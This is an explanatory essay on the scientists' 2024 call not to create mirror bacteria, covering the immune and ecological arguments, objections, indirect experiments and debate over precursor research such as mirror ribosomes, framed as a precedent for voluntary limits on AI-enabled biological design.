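# Scientists' restraint on mirror-image organisms as a precedent for voluntary limits on AI-enabled biological design

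## Mirror-image organisms, AI-enabled biodesign and kinds of voluntary limit

A mirror organism is a hypothetical living thing whose DNA, proteins and other biological molecules would all be mirror images of the natural ones. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science* by 38 scientists (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), argued against creating mirror organisms. Some of the 38 had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and no law obliged them to give up that goal. Their decision bears on the much larger field of AI-enabled biodesign, the use of AI models to design proteins, genomes or other biological parts, where many of the limits are also voluntary.

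### Mirror molecules and mirror organisms

Chirality is the handedness of a molecule. A chiral molecule has a mirror-image form that cannot lie exactly over it, even though both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) compares the two forms to a pair of hands, which are reflections of each other but do not match when one is laid on top of the other with both palms facing up. Louis Pasteur introduced the idea of chirality in the nineteenth century. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each molecule. The amino acids that make up proteins are almost all left-handed, and the sugars in DNA and RNA are right-handed. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) pointed out exceptions, including some right-handed amino acids in bacterial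 cell walls and penicillin. Why life settled on these forms remains unclear. One old suggestion is a "frozen accident", an early chance event that evolution could not later reverse.

Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and first author of the 2024 article, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, "My left glove won't fit my right hand." A protein of reversed handedness cannot bind to its usual partners in the body.

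A mirror molecule is a single biological molecule with the opposite handedness to the natural one, and chemists already make many of them, including some large working proteins. Michael Kay, a biochemist who develops mirror drugs and also signed the 2024 article, explained their appeal to drug designers in an interview with the University of Utah. Digestive enzymes break down ordinary protein drugs rapidly, sometimes within minutes, but do not recognise the mirror versions, so a mirror drug could last much longer in the body and make chronic illnesses easier to treat. Kay's laboratory builds such molecules chemically, and they cannot copy themselves. WHO therefore describes mirror molecules as "not a focus of concern", while allowing that they may carry some risk. Open questions include how the immune system would respond to long or repeated exposure.

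A mirror organism, unlike a mirror molecule, would be able to reproduce. Participants in the US National Academies' September 2025 workshop used "mirror life" to mean a synthetic, self-replicating organism made entirely of molecules of the opposite chirality, according to the proceedings. Scientists most often discuss mirror bacteria, because bacteria are among the simplest organisms. Existing life could not evolve into a mirror bacterium, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. A mirror bacterium would exist only if people built it. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a paper that the research institute RAND published in November, Glickstein (2026) confirms that mirror life does not yet exist and estimates that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to 30 years. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026, in *'Mirror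 life is a very, very bad idea'*, that no research group was known to be building a mirror organism, although the EU, the US and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

The fear is that immune systems and the natural predators of bacteria depend on the same handedness-specific fit between molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and keep multiplying. Some chemists think this fear is exaggerated. Even so, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of a self-replicating mirror organism as "extraordinarily high".

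Loose use of the term "mirror life" can blur this contrast. *Mirror life* (2025), a British government advice note, summarises an expert roundtable at which participants observed that people apply the term to individual molecules as well as to organisms. A ban on everything given that name could therefore halt useful work on medicines and new materials. Precursor research falls between work on molecules and work on organisms. It has other aims, but its results could also bring a mirror organism closer, and scientists disagree about how much of it should stop.

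### Dual-use research

Precursor research is a special case of a much older problem, dual-use research, which is done for benefit but whose results could also cause harm in the wrong hands. The US government uses a narrower term, dual-use research of concern, for life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply, with serious consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, notes that other countries have adopted this definition, and gives as examples the artificial synthesis of a live polio virus and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

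The people who misuse research are usually not the people who did it. Any limit therefore falls mainly on scientists who mean no harm, with real losses for them and for everyone who might have gained from their work. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* points out that it is often unclear how to prevent misuse without also losing the benefit.

The scientists who gave up their ambition to make mirror bacteria lost unusually little practical benefit. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 article and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the opposite. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits in mirror life beyond scientific curiosity and technical ambition. The main practical benefit would be the large-scale manufacture of mirror molecules, but chemical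 methods could probably supply enough of those.

### What AI models do in biology

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from biological data, such as protein sequences and structures, and then predict or design molecules or sequences. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released in December 2025, designs new proteins, and anyone can download it. Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, however, give outsiders no access to their latest models, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026). Scientists build biological design tools mainly to find drugs and treat disease, but *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (Rosetta Commons, 2026) acknowledges that the same tools can help someone understand or generate harmful agents. The tools have also been hard to use, because a user must pick the right one, prepare the data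 correctly and interpret a technical result, all of which takes training in both biology and computing.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mostly from text and can explain, advise and write software on almost any subject, including biology. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) was early in separating the risks of the two kinds of model. A US commission on biotechnology, NSCEB (2024), advised policymakers to ask which kind of tool was in use, how skilled the user was and what the user intended. The distinction is now less clear because developers have turned general-purpose models into agents, which can plan a task and operate other software, including biological design tools. Teran describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory owned by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Frontier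 AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies two risks in such combinations: less skilled people may become able to do work that used to require an expert, and experts may gain abilities that nobody had before.

Chatbots and biological design tools reach their users in different ways, so a single kind of limit is unlikely to suit both. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can refuse a request or close an account. In 2025, several developers added stronger safeguards because tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Nobody can impose such controls on a design tool that thousands of people have already downloaded. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled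 Biological Tools*, Halstead also expects these tools to need their own policy response.

### From personal abstention to binding law

The National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) lists several kinds of limit on research, including laws, international agreements, voluntary guidelines, conditions of funding and codes of conduct. One way to compare them is to ask who could breach each one and what would follow. A breach here means any act that crosses the agreed limit, by anyone able to do the work, whether or not they ever agreed to the limit. The definition includes outsiders because if one of them makes the dangerous thing, the limit has failed, even if everyone who agreed to it complied.

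The weakest limit is personal abstention, a scientist's own decision not to do something. Scientists make such decisions constantly when they choose what to work on and what to submit for publication. They can also change their minds in private, without penalty. Other people may never learn that a limit existed, and colleagues remain free to do the same experiment.

A public pledge puts the decision on record. Signatories who break it risk embarrassment and losing their colleagues' trust, though they keep their posts, laboratories and grants. Those who never signed risk even less. The 2024 article resembles a pledge, but its authors said what they thought everyone should do and did not sign a formal commitment about their own work.

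In a voluntary moratorium, a whole community agrees to halt a kind of research without a law to enforce the agreement. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed a global moratorium on research explicitly intended to advance mirror cells. Scientists who agree to stop together have less reason to fear that a rival will get there first than scientists who make separate pledges. But participants can still defect, and laboratories that never joined can do the research anyway. The others can do little more than condemn them, refuse to collaborate with them or withdraw professional honours.

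Salloch warns that scientists' self-regulation carries a bias towards avoiding restrictions on research, and argues that biosecurity concerns many people outside the scientific community. An AI expert interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* saw the danger of putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". Another interviewee argued that there is no alternative, since only the people at the cutting edge understand what needs governing. Both points seem right, and they conflict in every voluntary scheme.

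Funders can restrain scientists who have not agreed to any voluntary limit. If the main sources of money refuse to support a line of work, most laboratories cannot afford to pursue it, and a researcher who breaks the terms of a grant may lose it. Researchers who get their money elsewhere can avoid these limits. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a 2012 US policy on dual-use research that required researchers working with any of 15 high-concern pathogens and toxins to draw up plans to reduce the risk. If a plan was inadequate, the funding agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their publications, or it could classify the research or withdraw its support. The policy did not apply to research that the government did not fund. Funding rules do sometimes influence institutions they do not formally cover. *Pathogen Security* reports that American guidelines on genetic engineering,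 formally tied to federal money, spread to institutions that received none.

Journals and suppliers can also restrict research. A journal can decline to publish a dangerous result, but by then the work is complete. Editors may lack the expertise to judge the risk, and once a manuscript exists it is, as *One Study, Two Paths* puts it, "virtually impossible to control its spread worldwide". The author can also try another journal. A supplier can prevent more because it can refuse an order before the experiment takes place. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer, a practice known as synthesis screening. But a customer refused by one company can look for another that does not check. Scientists interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* noted that the industry's consortium was largely voluntary and covered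 only about 80% of orders.

Binding law is the strongest kind of limit because it applies to everyone within a state's territory and the state can inspect, fine and imprison. But people can still break it in secret, and it does not bind laboratories in countries without such a law. Treaties only partly close that gap. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons, yet Salloch finds that it contains no concrete suggestions for what each country should do at home. Law can also threaten academic freedom, and statutes are harder to revise than guidelines. Because law is slow to make, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge the United States in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* to start now on legislation and treaties.

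The order from abstention to law is only approximate. A funder that pays for most of a field may restrain it more effectively than a law that no official enforces. A limit can also change form. In February 2026 two US senators introduced a bill that would turn DNA suppliers' voluntary checks into a legal duty.

### One case and a larger field

The mirror-life scientists gave up their own goal early, which Kay described as a chance to set the limits "before anyone's livelihood depends on this". AI-enabled biodesign is a much larger and more useful field, and many livelihoods already depend on it. Teran reports that Anthropic has bought a drug-discovery company, that OpenAI has formed partnerships with biotechnology firms and that drug companies are supplying private data to train new models. Limits on this work might deprive these organisations of products and income, and patients of treatments.

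Any such limit becomes harder to keep as the work gets cheaper and easier, because more people can do it and the limit depends on all of them showing restraint. Irreversible harm also makes a limit harder to keep, because a single breach may be enough to defeat its purpose and a later penalty cannot undo the damage.

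## The 2024 warning against creating mirror bacteria

### From a letter in 1992 to a working group in 2024

In 1992 three scientists at the Scripps Research Institute in California built an enzyme from HIV in both natural and mirror form, and showed that each form cut only targets of its own handedness. James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, chemists at Purdue University, replied in a letter to *Science*. They thought the result obvious, and argued that mirror life would be as viable in the laboratory as ordinary life and, if it escaped, would have "a built-in immunity to attack" from natural organisms. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse quote the chemists' advice that anyone hoping to make such life should consider these matters "in detail before getting started" and prepare for trouble with colleagues, politicians and the public.

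For three decades the letter had little effect. In *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, Smith (2025) lists only one other warning before 2024, a 2010 *Wired* article pointing out that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to limit it. Meanwhile, several governments funded research toward mirror life. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that China's national science foundation supported research on a mirror version of the machinery that reads genes, and that the European Commission funded a consortium called MirrorBio with similar goals.

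In the United States the money came through a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on synthetic cells. The NSF called for proposals in 2018 and invited applicants from many disciplines to a five-day workshop called an Ideas Lab (National Academies, *URoL*, 2023). The workshop took place in late February 2019. *Unlikely gathering of scientists generates extraordinary research team* (Osowski, 2019) describes scientists who rarely spoke to one another sharing a room while facilitators pushed them towards more daring ideas.

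That September the NSF began funding a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The award record on Grantome, a database of research grants, shows $2,814,014 to the University of California San Diego for the four years to August 2023, which fits the $3 million that McCarty and Moorhouse report. But the university announced $4 million under the same award number in Dillon's statement, *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*. The statement covers researchers at five institutions, of which the record includes only San Diego, so the missing $1.2 million or so may have gone to a partner through a second grant.

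One of the project's five strands was to look for gaps in the ethical, legal and environmental rules on synthetic cells, and a sociologist was to lead a bioethics panel. But the researchers planned to study the risks while they worked towards building the cell, and nothing in the published plan required them to wait for the results. Four of the five project scientists Dillon names (Neal Devaraj, Farren Isaacs, Irene Chen and Katarzyna Adamala) later signed the 2024 article.

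The doubts came from outside the project. Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on threats such as pandemics and artificial intelligence, began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces the idea to someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group, while Zimmer (2024), writing in the New York Times, reports that Esvelt took his worries to Open Philanthropy. Esvelt had argued for limits on promising biology before. In 2013 he pioneered a technique for spreading a genetic change through an animal population, and almost at once he argued against using it for profit until safeguards existed.

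Esvelt was not an expert in all the relevant fields, so he began calling people who were. One night in February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University. He hoped Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning, but according to Ornes, Relman was troubled by what he heard.

Open Philanthropy then brought Adamala and others who worked on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. Jonathan Jones, a plant biologist in Norwich, told Zimmer that the discussion at first felt like science fiction. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Scientific American that many in the group assumed a mirror bacterium would starve outside a laboratory. They spent weeks searching the literature for a reason to dismiss the danger. The evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told Zimmer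 that all of them had tried to "shoot it down" and failed. In December 2024 the group, with Glass and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak as co-chairs, published a 299-page technical report and the much shorter *Science* article.

The article states that most of its 38 authors were "initially skeptical" that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Their change of mind is some evidence that the risks are serious, especially coming from those who had wanted to build the organism. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who stayed sceptical would have had no reason to sign, and the organisation that convened the group was already worried.

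Adamala had found the prospect of a mirror cell thrilling, and told Zimmer it would have been "a second tree of life". After the discussions she and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells, and she told Scientific American that the properties that had attracted them to the field were now "the reasons we're terrified of it". The NSF award had by then passed its end date, so they formally gave up no current grant, but they did give up the next stage of a project that several of them had regarded as a long-term ambition.

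### The argument of the *Science* article

Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but the authors argue that one might still be able to live outside a laboratory because some nutrients have no handedness. Experiments have shown that common bacteria can grow on such nutrients alone, and the laws of chemistry are the same for both forms of a molecule, so a mirror copy of the same bacterium should grow on them equally well. Yasmine Belkaid, president of the Institut Pasteur and one of the 38 authors, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI (2025)) that this was among the most important findings, because it means mirror bacteria might be able to grow inside the human body. Nobody knows how fast they would grow there.

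Adamala and colleagues also expect mirror bacteria to disrupt two immune processes in animals. In the first, molecular sensors detect bacteria by binding to certain common bacterial molecules, nearly all of which are chiral. The second, slower process cuts up the invader's proteins and shows the pieces to specialised cells, which then help to produce antibodies. Experiments support this premise. Mirror proteins resist the cutting, and mice injected with them made no detectable antibodies, though mice injected with the ordinary versions did. Mice that lack the sensors die quickly of infections that healthy mice clear.

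People with one rare inherited disorder lack a working version of the receptor that displays protein fragments to the immune system, and they often die in childhood of infections with common microbes. One of the 38, writing in Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them*, uses this disorder to illustrate part of what a mirror infection might do, and adds that mirror bacteria would probably evade several defences at once. All this evidence comes from single molecules or from immune systems with a known defect. The 38 infer from it that a healthy human body would fail to stop a whole mirror bacterium, and that many other animals and plants would too, though scientists have studied their immune systems much less.

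Mirror bacteria might also escape the predators that kill natural bacteria. Viruses called phages kill many bacteria, and amoebae and other microbes eat them. A phage has to fit the surface of a bacterium and then use the bacterium's machinery to copy itself, so a natural phage could not infect a mirror bacterium. This follows from basic chemistry and is hardly disputed. The scientists who issued the warning are less sure about the microbes that eat bacteria, saying only that they "may" find mirror cells hard to consume. They then reason by analogy with invasive species that an organism with few natural enemies might spread through many ecosystems, evolve as it spread, and repeatedly expose people, animals and crops to infection. No experiment directly supports that last step. McCarty and Moorhouse cite the precedent of a fungus that global trade carried to amphibians without immunity to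 it, and that has driven at least 90 species extinct. The precedent is limited because the fungus attacks only one group of animals, while the fear is that mirror bacteria would be less specialised.

The authors then consider whether scientists could make a mirror bacterium and keep it safely, and they distinguish containment from security. Containment means preventing an escape, either with sealed rooms or by making the organism depend on something it can get only in the laboratory. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked through a pipe from a British laboratory that worked under the strictest precautions, and about 2,000 animals died in the outbreak. Security is a harder standard to meet. It requires that nobody, now or later, could use the organism to do great harm through negligence or malice. The authors argue that even a mirror bacterium that could not survive outdoors would fail this test,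 because other people could remove its safeguards or repeat the method without them. Past accidents are solid evidence that containment can fail, while the argument about security rests on a prediction about what people would do with published knowledge. That argument would apply even if containment were perfect.

The scientists also do not expect to be able to repair the damage. They accept that antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror phages that prey on mirror bacteria might protect some people and places. But they argue that nobody could treat every forest, river and field, and that infections could return as long as any mirror bacteria survived. No trial has tested this judgement about logistics and ecology, but the poor record of attempts to remove established invasive species makes it easy to believe.

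The last premise is that the benefits would be limited. Mirror bacteria might serve as factories that natural phages would not infect. Phages can wipe out an industrial tank of ordinary bacteria at great expense. Zimmer reports that mirror bacteria might also make larger and more powerful mirror proteins. The scientists who issued the warning reply that other methods can produce mirror molecules. That argument depends on the state of chemistry, and it could weaken if a valuable drug proved too large or too costly to make without mirror bacteria.

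"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" concludes that the potential benefits of creating mirror bacteria cannot justify the risks. It describes lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species as a possibility that scientists "cannot rule out", and warns that even a mirror bacterium with fewer hosts and habitats could cause irreversible harm. If the benefits are small and the harm would be permanent, a modest probability of harm is reason enough not to create one. To overturn this conclusion, a critic would have to show that the probability is very low or that the benefits are much larger than the paper assumes.

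### What the authors recommended

The scientists' central recommendation is that nobody should create mirror bacteria or any other mirror organism, even one with built-in containment. They ask that research with that goal "not be permitted" and that funders say openly that they will not pay for it. They also recommend steps to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They suggest that governments consider passing new laws and monitoring purchases of the ingredients of mirror DNA and RNA. They want these measures to leave several difficult, costly and slow steps in the way of anyone who tried to make a mirror organism. They also want regular reviews as science advances.

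"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" proposes no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for drugs or laboratory research, so long as the work does not aim at a mirror bacterium. It says most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness should continue, because much of it does not directly help anyone create a mirror bacterium and it has great scientific value. It also favours research on the danger itself, including how the immune system responds to mirror molecules and how to detect a release. It recommends that any work on countermeasures be open and international, so that other countries can trust its purpose, and that none of it produce a mirror bacterium or its key precursors. The main dispute since then has been over which precursor research to permit.

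Later descriptions of the scientists' proposal are often less precise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says they called for a moratorium on mirror life research until people understand the risks better and have safeguards in place. The proposal covers less research than that, since it exempts most current work on mirror molecules. But it restricts creating mirror bacteria more strictly than a pause would, because it sets no date for reconsideration and does not accept safeguards as a reason to go ahead.

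The authors write that mirror organisms should not be created "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create one. They invite criticism and call their recommendations a starting point for discussion, but they do not define compelling evidence or propose a body to judge it. They wrote as individuals, so their statement did not commit the universities and institutes that employ them.

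### Scientific objections to the hazard

Andrew Ellington, who builds synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. The scientists who issued the warning agree that mirror bacteria would be worse at obtaining many nutrients, but they think a lower death rate might more than make up for slower growth. McCarty and Moorhouse calculate that if the descendants of one mirror cell increased by only 10% a day, they would outnumber all the bacteria on Earth in about two years. But this calculation assumes unlimited food, and natural bacteria would have the advantage in competing for food. If Ellington is right about soil and water, mirror bacteria would spread less widely, but they would still endanger an infected person or animal, because that danger depends on growth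 inside a body, where the competition is different.

David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, although he found the technical report more reasoned. According to AAI, he wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system could respond, the complex machinery bacteria need to cause disease, and the many drugs that might work against them.

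His point about immunity has some support, because not every defence depends on handedness. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes*, a 2025 counter-argument, points to one branch of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes. This branch is always active, and the body's own cells survive because they carry proteins that switch it off. Ordinary disease-causing bacteria have their own tools for surviving it, but these work only against molecules of natural handedness. Mirror versions of those tools would not fit, so on this view mirror bacteria would be unusually exposed. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to mirror bacteria, agrees that parts of complement and some antimicrobial molecules could keep working, but doubts that the body would produce enough of them if its sensors never signalled an infection. That objection is weaker for the branch of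 complement that is always active, since it does not need a signal.

The comparison with immune-deficient patients has a related weakness. The bacteria that kill those patients have evolved alongside humans and can resist the defences that remain. More defences would fail against a mirror bacterium than fail in most such patients, but the bacterium might also be less able to resist the ones that still worked. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

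Another objection concerns glycans, the sugars that coat cells. Ting Zhu, a chemist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror enzymes, raises it, as do Derda and colleagues in a letter responding to the *Science* article. Glycans help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and their handedness varies among species far more than that of proteins or DNA. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than experiments with isolated mirror proteins suggest. Ireland also cites the variety of glycans as a reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system.

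Known immune responses suggest that mammals would have some defence against mirror bacteria. Some natural bacteria have right-handed amino acids in their outer coats, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) describes an experimental vaccine made from this material in the coat of the anthrax bacterium. The vaccine produced antibodies and helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. The article concludes that mammals are "not completely defenseless", but adds that this response probably lacks the help of T cells, which ordinarily strengthen it, and that depending on it for survival would not be ideal.

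The critics have identified defences that might still work against mirror bacteria, but have not shown that they would be enough. The technical report also acknowledges several of them. Michael Kay, one of the 38, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk. McCarty and Moorhouse, who support the warning, observe that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report.

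Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The committee has 20 members and 20 deputies, appointed by the federal agriculture ministry, and normally assesses the risks of genetically modified organisms (ZKBS, 2026). Because it was independent of Open Philanthropy's working group and its members assess biological hazards professionally, its support carries more weight than another signature on the article would have. However, the committee still had no observation of a mirror bacterium in a living host to review.

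### Why nobody can safely run the decisive test

Infecting an animal with a mirror bacterium would test the warning directly, but somebody would first have to make the bacterium, which is what the scientists who issued the warning want to prevent. Even if the work were done in a sealed laboratory, the organism and the method would then exist, and other people could copy them. A reassuring result would not settle much either. Esvelt points out that even if the first mirror bacterium were too fragile to survive in a body, later versions might not be.

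Scientists therefore have to test the premises one at a time, using parts or substitutes. Antibiotics allow a particularly good substitute. Most are chiral, and a mirror drug acts on a natural bacterium exactly as the natural drug would act on a mirror bacterium. Researchers can learn how well an antibiotic would work against mirror bacteria by testing its mirror version on ordinary ones, without making anything that can reproduce.

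Kleinman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, tested mirror versions of four approved antibiotics on 18 kinds of ordinary bacteria. Three had no effect at any concentration tested. The fourth slightly affected a few bacteria but was at least 500 times weaker than the original. The researchers concluded that the ordinary drugs would probably fail against mirror bacteria. Earlier computer simulations had pointed the same way. Ireland reports that few existing antibiotics looked likely to work in simulations the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in November 2025. *Computational Perspectives on Amoxicillin and Staphylococcus Aureus in Mirror Life* reached the same conclusion about amoxicillin. Such simulations estimate whether a drug will bind to its target, and are weaker evidence than the laboratory result.

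This evidence counts against Perrin's hope that existing drugs would contain an outbreak, although a minority of antibiotics should still work because they have no handedness or contain both forms. The same study gives some grounds for optimism about treatment. Mirror versions of the four drugs should be as potent against mirror bacteria as the originals are against natural ones. Mice tolerated single doses, but the highest dose of two of the drugs was fatal. Fragments of mirror protein attached to an ordinary carrier protein also made mice produce antibodies, a first step towards a vaccine. In eLife's editorial assessment, the evidence was solid on the core observations but incomplete in other respects, and the study extrapolated too far. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, which matters less than usual because some of its results weaken the case for alarm and others strengthen it. The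 findings concern patients whom doctors can reach, so they do not rebut the argument that nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

Immunity can't be tested with an equally simple substitute, because nobody can make a mirror mouse to infect with ordinary bacteria. Researchers can instead test how immune cells or animals react to mirror molecules, including the glycans in dispute. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that this should be checked next, and his organisation has listed experiments that would not bring a mirror organism closer. The NSF has also awarded $400,000 to the University of New Mexico for work on cell-free systems, which use the contents of cells without any living cell. One stated purpose is to improve understanding of the threat from mirror life.

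If such experiments showed that immune cells react strongly to a range of mirror molecules, the first and most alarming part of the argument would look much weaker. But a whole bacterium may behave differently from its parts, and tests on a few species cannot show how every animal and plant would respond. The condition for reversal will therefore be hard to meet, because the evidence can only be indirect and the authors never said how much of it would be enough.

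### The time to feasibility

Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Zimmer in 2024, Smith in 2025 and Glickstein all give a range of ten to 30 years, so the published estimate has not visibly shortened since the warning. The estimate is an expert judgement, and the wide range shows that it is rough.

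Estimates of the cost vary as well. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives a figure of about half a billion dollars. The co-author who wrote in Scientific American compares the effort to the Human Genome Project, which cost billions. Zhu considers a mirror organism well beyond the reach of present science. Adamala is more confident that one is possible. She says she could list the necessary steps, and that none depends on a breakthrough that might never come. Progress in AI might speed up the work, although current models have little training data on mirror molecules.

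Ellington's other complaint is based on the long delay and doesn't depend on his being right about competition. He compared the warning to "banning the transistor" for fear of cybercrime 30 years later, and he worries that governments will respond by stifling useful research. The comparison works best against broad restrictions. An early ban on the transistor would have prevented enormous benefits, while the authors want to forbid an organism whose benefits they consider slight and to leave most mirror chemistry alone. Ellington's worry about what regulators would do is harder to dismiss, because the authors cannot control how governments read their advice.

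People who favour acting early still have to decide how early to act. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, who has discussed possible futures for mirror biology with policymakers, funders and scientists, told Ireland that many of them think it is too soon to intervene. She wants them to say now what signs would change their minds and who is responsible for watching for those signs.

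## The dispute over which earlier research to stop

The dispute is about the precursor research that falls between making mirror molecules and creating mirror organisms. John Glass, who co-chaired the group behind the 2024 warning, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, according to BBC Science Focus. Imperiale and co-authors used a framework they had developed for experiments on infectious agents and concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing, but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits. Most people on either side of the dispute would accept both conclusions.

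Much of the dispute concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins, which could speed up the search for new drugs, but any mirror cell would also need one. Scientists disagree about whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, which nobody has done so far.

### Checkpoints on a slippery slope

Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs signed the 2024 article. They also belonged to a group of five, with a philosopher of science, a social ethicist and a bioethicist, that had met about four times a year since around 2020 to discuss the ethics of mirror molecules. In the summer of 2025 the group published *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025), which agrees that nobody should create mirror bacteria but calls the 2024 statement "strong but incomplete".

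They complain that people can read a ban on the end product, with no stated line before it, in two opposite ways. A permissive reader could continue any precursor research until making a mirror bacterium had become almost trivial. A strict reader could forbid anything that might one day help somebody make one, which would cover a great deal, since "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge". This criticism is a little harsh, because Adamala and colleagues did name two things that nobody should produce, a complete mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. But both come late in the process, and neither would help a chemist decide whether to apply for a grant to work on mirror ribosomes. NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, has also asked scientists and security experts to set boundaries well short of a mirror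 organism.

Evans and colleagues describe the research as a slippery slope, with ordinary biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. They want barriers across the slope, so that scientists could work freely above a barrier but not below it. A good barrier would have to pass two tests.

The first test is that it must be obvious when someone crosses the line. A National Academies committee once proposed allowing doctors to edit human genes to treat serious diseases but not other conditions. Everyone agrees that sickle cell disease is serious, but people disagree about deafness or extreme shortness, so researchers could move from one condition to the next without reaching a clear place to stop. The second test is that people must see a moral reason to stop at the line and not a little further on. A rule that let scientists mix human cells into the embryos of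 animals only below a certain level of intelligence would fail this test, because intelligence varies by degrees and nobody could justify stopping at rats instead of pigs. The group gives the line between heritable and non-heritable editing of human genes as an example that passes both tests.

These barriers are checkpoints where research stops while scientists and the public weigh the benefits and risks. They may then keep the barrier or let research continue to the next one. The group borrows the idea partly from a 2016 National Academies plan for gene drives, the gene-spreading technique that Esvelt pioneered. Under that plan, researchers would start with contained trials, move to field trials and then monitor what they had released, with a reassessment and a possible halt at each step.

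Evans and colleagues offer five possible barriers for mirror biology. The earliest would stop some research on cells of ordinary handedness that could benefit medicine. The last would allow mirror bacteria that could live only under tightly controlled laboratory conditions, an option the 2024 article rules out. The group doesn't endorse any one barrier, but suggests that making a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step "for now". Whether a scientist had made one would be "crystal clear", and banning this step would not affect most research on ordinary cells.

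The mirror ribosome easily passes the first test but does less well on the second, because few people outside biology know what a ribosome is, and a mirror version is unlikely to trouble them. The idea of a dangerous thing that copies itself has far more cultural force, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, but a limit set there would take effect only after most of the work was done. Experts may therefore need to keep explaining why a line drawn early enough to be safe matters.

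Where law is impractical, the group would rely on institutional rules and social norms, because most researchers do not want to be formally disciplined or known as rogue scientists. Such norms do not deter someone who wants to cause harm.

### The case for a firebreak

*A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) contains two replies to the essay. In the first, a senior physical scientist at RAND calls the checkpoint procedure an excellent way for legitimate researchers to decide what to do, but objects that it takes too little account of people who would build and release a mirror organism on purpose.

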